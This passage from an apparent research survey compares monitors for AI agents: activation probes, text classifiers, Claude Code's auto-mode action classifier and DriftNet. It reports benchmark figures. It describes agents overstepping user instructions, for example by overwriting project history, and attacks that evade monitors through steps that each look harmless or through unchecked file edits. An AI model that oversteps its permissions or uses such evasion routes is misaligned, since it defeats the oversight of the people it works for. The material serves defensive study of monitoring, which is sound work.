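A prompted Llama-3.3-70B could also reuse its computation from the conversation if the question came at the end. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* mentions this option but doesn't test it. With a 1,000-token conversation and a 50-token question, the model would process 50 extra tokens instead of 1,050, which would still take more than 400,000 times as much compute as the probe.

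### How the case for probes has changed since 2024

An earlier workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring* (2024), reported that probes were competitive with strong text classifiers, held up better against attackers at every level of access, and made errors uncorrelated with those of text classifiers.

Later work broadly supports the first claim, but the result depends on how good the text monitor is. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that some probes on GPT-4o did better than prompting the model. The high-stakes probes described above beat a prompted Llama-3.3-70B only after extra training on examples from the test datasets. According to the high-stakes paper, the likely reasons for this difference are that its test data differed more from its training data and that more work went into its prompts.

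The choice of prompt can greatly affect how well a language model detects attacks. Fomin tried four prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B to look for attacks. They caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. The best usable prompt, which included three worked examples, caught 46% with a 3.5% false-alarm rate. A probe on the same model caught 68% at almost the same false-alarm rate. A study that compares a probe with only one prompt could therefore make the probe look much better or worse than it is.

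Probes haven't always been harder for attackers to evade than text classifiers. In the LLMail-Inject contest, the probe TaskTracker was harder to evade than a text classifier. But the adaptive attacks that Aremu and colleagues tested evaded an ordinary probe more often than they evaded two text classifiers.

### The action classifier in Claude Code

The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design. Anthropic withholds both tool outputs and the agent's own messages from the classifier. Withholding the messages keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had already approved a deletion.

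Anthropic found that the classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs. When it received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter outputs a single token and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

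| | False alarms, real tool calls | Missed overreaching actions | Missed synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

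The classifier makes far more errors on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The system missed 81% of the actions that went too far. Agents made 37% of all their changes by editing project files, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. These rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary use, because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

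The results for prompt injection look much better, but only partly because of the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on, but the average success rate without it was only 0.09%, which left almost nothing to prevent. The effect of automatic review is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's own review mode cut the attack success rate from 19.0% to 5.8%.

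Willison (2026) responded to Anthropic's result by asking for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Rehberger published the successful attack on auto mode mentioned earlier. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, every step of the attack was reasonable by itself, which makes such an attack hard to detect for a classifier that judges one action at a time. Rehberger's success rates are rough because they come from only five runs per version.

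### Reading the log of a whole run

Some attacks are easier to recognise from a whole sequence of actions. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's log, including its tool calls, their outputs and any written reasoning. It needs no activations, so it can also monitor agents built on closed models.

DriftNet uses an existing text encoder to turn each step into a list of 768 numbers. It adds four numbers that describe the action's destination, such as whether an email is going to someone outside the user's contacts. A network with fewer than two million parameters then takes the whole sequence as input and predicts whether an attack succeeded. It also labels each step as harmless, the point where the injection arrived, an action for the attacker, or an injection that the agent resisted.

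In a test on 1,722 synthetic runs, DriftNet caught 98.5% of the successful attacks and flagged 1.5% of the other runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.983. It raised no alarms on the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection. Distinguishing agents that obey an injection from those merely exposed to one is difficult with probes, but DriftNet had the advantage of access to the agent's actions. In 98.7% of the attacked runs, it also identified the exact step where the injection arrived.

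A simpler classifier that counted features such as outside recipients and suspicious keywords caught 90% of attacks that took over the rest of the run. It caught only 11% of attacks after which the agent soon returned to its task, while DriftNet caught 99%. Of DriftNet's 12 misses, eight were attacks that the agent carried out only after several normal steps. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, so some of these misses may reflect errors in the data.

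These scores probably overstate how well DriftNet would do in practice. One language model generated all the runs, which had only 3 to 11 steps. Many runs also share the same fictional user and company, whose names DriftNet's text encoder can read. Looking up which fictional world a run came from predicts whether it contains a successful attack 87% of the time. Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test attackers who adapt to the monitor. As tested, DriftNet scores a run only after it finishes, so it can help an operator decide what to undo but can't stop the first harmful action.

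### Whether the monitors miss different attacks

Combining two monitors improves detection only if the second catches some attacks that the first misses. The second monitor's detection rate on those missed attacks measures how much it adds. If this rate is much lower than its usual rate, the two monitors miss many of the same attacks, and combining them adds little.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (5%), so using both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

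Probes and text classifiers seem to complement each other. In Fomin's tests, with each at a 3% false-alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 caught many more harmful requests and the probe caught many more indirect injections. Flagging any text that either monitor flagged would catch at least 97% of the requests and 60% of the injections, with false alarms on at most 6% of harmless texts. With its threshold lowered to give a 6.8% false-alarm rate, the probe alone caught only 70% of the requests and 67% of the injections. The combination would be much better for harmful requests and might be slightly worse for injections.

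In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many multi-turn attacks as the rolling attention probe, but it flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with 7% for the probe. These different weaknesses help explain why a cascade of the two did slightly better than either alone, as did Anthropic's combination of a probe and a Haiku classifier.

In the high-stakes study, averaging a probe's scores with a language model's often improved results, even when the language model was the weaker monitor. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B improved the probe's results, but adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B made them much worse. No combination beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B alone. A second monitor therefore has to be reasonably accurate, as well as different from the first, to improve results.

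Training two monitors on the same data can give them the same faults, as happened with the probe and the text-only filter that Kale and Vishwanath tested.

An action classifier judges the resulting action and never reads the planted text, so it probably fails on different cases from a probe. But Anthropic's attack results for auto mode don't separate the classifier's effect from the probe's, so we don't know how often the classifier stops an attack that got past the probe.

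### Updating a monitor and explaining its flags

A probe is quick to retrain, and 32 labelled examples from a new application were enough to improve the high-stakes probe. But the operator must recheck a probe whenever the monitored model changes. Text and action classifiers don't depend on that model's activations, and an operator can often change a prompted classifier by rewriting its instructions. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that auto mode missed, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

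A probe's score doesn't show why the probe flagged something. Fomin's version built on a sparse autoencoder can list the features that contributed most. For one jailbreak that asked the model to play an AI from a universe without restrictions, these included toxic roleplay and harmful AI responses. But on Llama-3.1-8B, this version had a lower AUROC on unfamiliar datasets than the ordinary probe (0.838 against 0.912). When Auto mode's classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and DriftNet identifies the step where the attack began.

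The table compares the four kinds of monitor. The detection and false-alarm figures for the probe and the text classifier come from the same test by Fomin. The other figures come from different tests, so they don't show which monitor is best.

| | Probe | Text classifier | Action classifier (auto mode) | Log reader (DriftNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's activations | The text | User messages, tool calls and the power to block a call | The run's log and the user's contacts |
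| Delay | Under 4% if well built | About 20 milliseconds to over a second per check | One short check per covered action, longer if flagged | None, but the verdict comes after the run |
| Computing cost | About a millionth of an 8B classifier's | A full pass through a second model | A pass through a large model for each covered action | A text encoder and a very small network |
| Detection | 60% of indirect injections | 27% of indirect injections (Llama Guard 3) | 83% of overreaching actions, 94% of synthetic leaks | 98.5% of successful synthetic attacks |
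| False alarms | 3% of harmless texts | 3% of harmless texts | 0.4% of real tool calls | 1.5% of runs without a successful attack |
| Updating | Fast, but necessary after many model changes | Rewrite the prompt or retrain | Rewrite the rules | Retrain on runs with labelled steps |
| Explaining a flag | Hard from the score alone | Easier if the classifier gives reasons | Gives a reason for each block | Marks the injection and the actions that followed |
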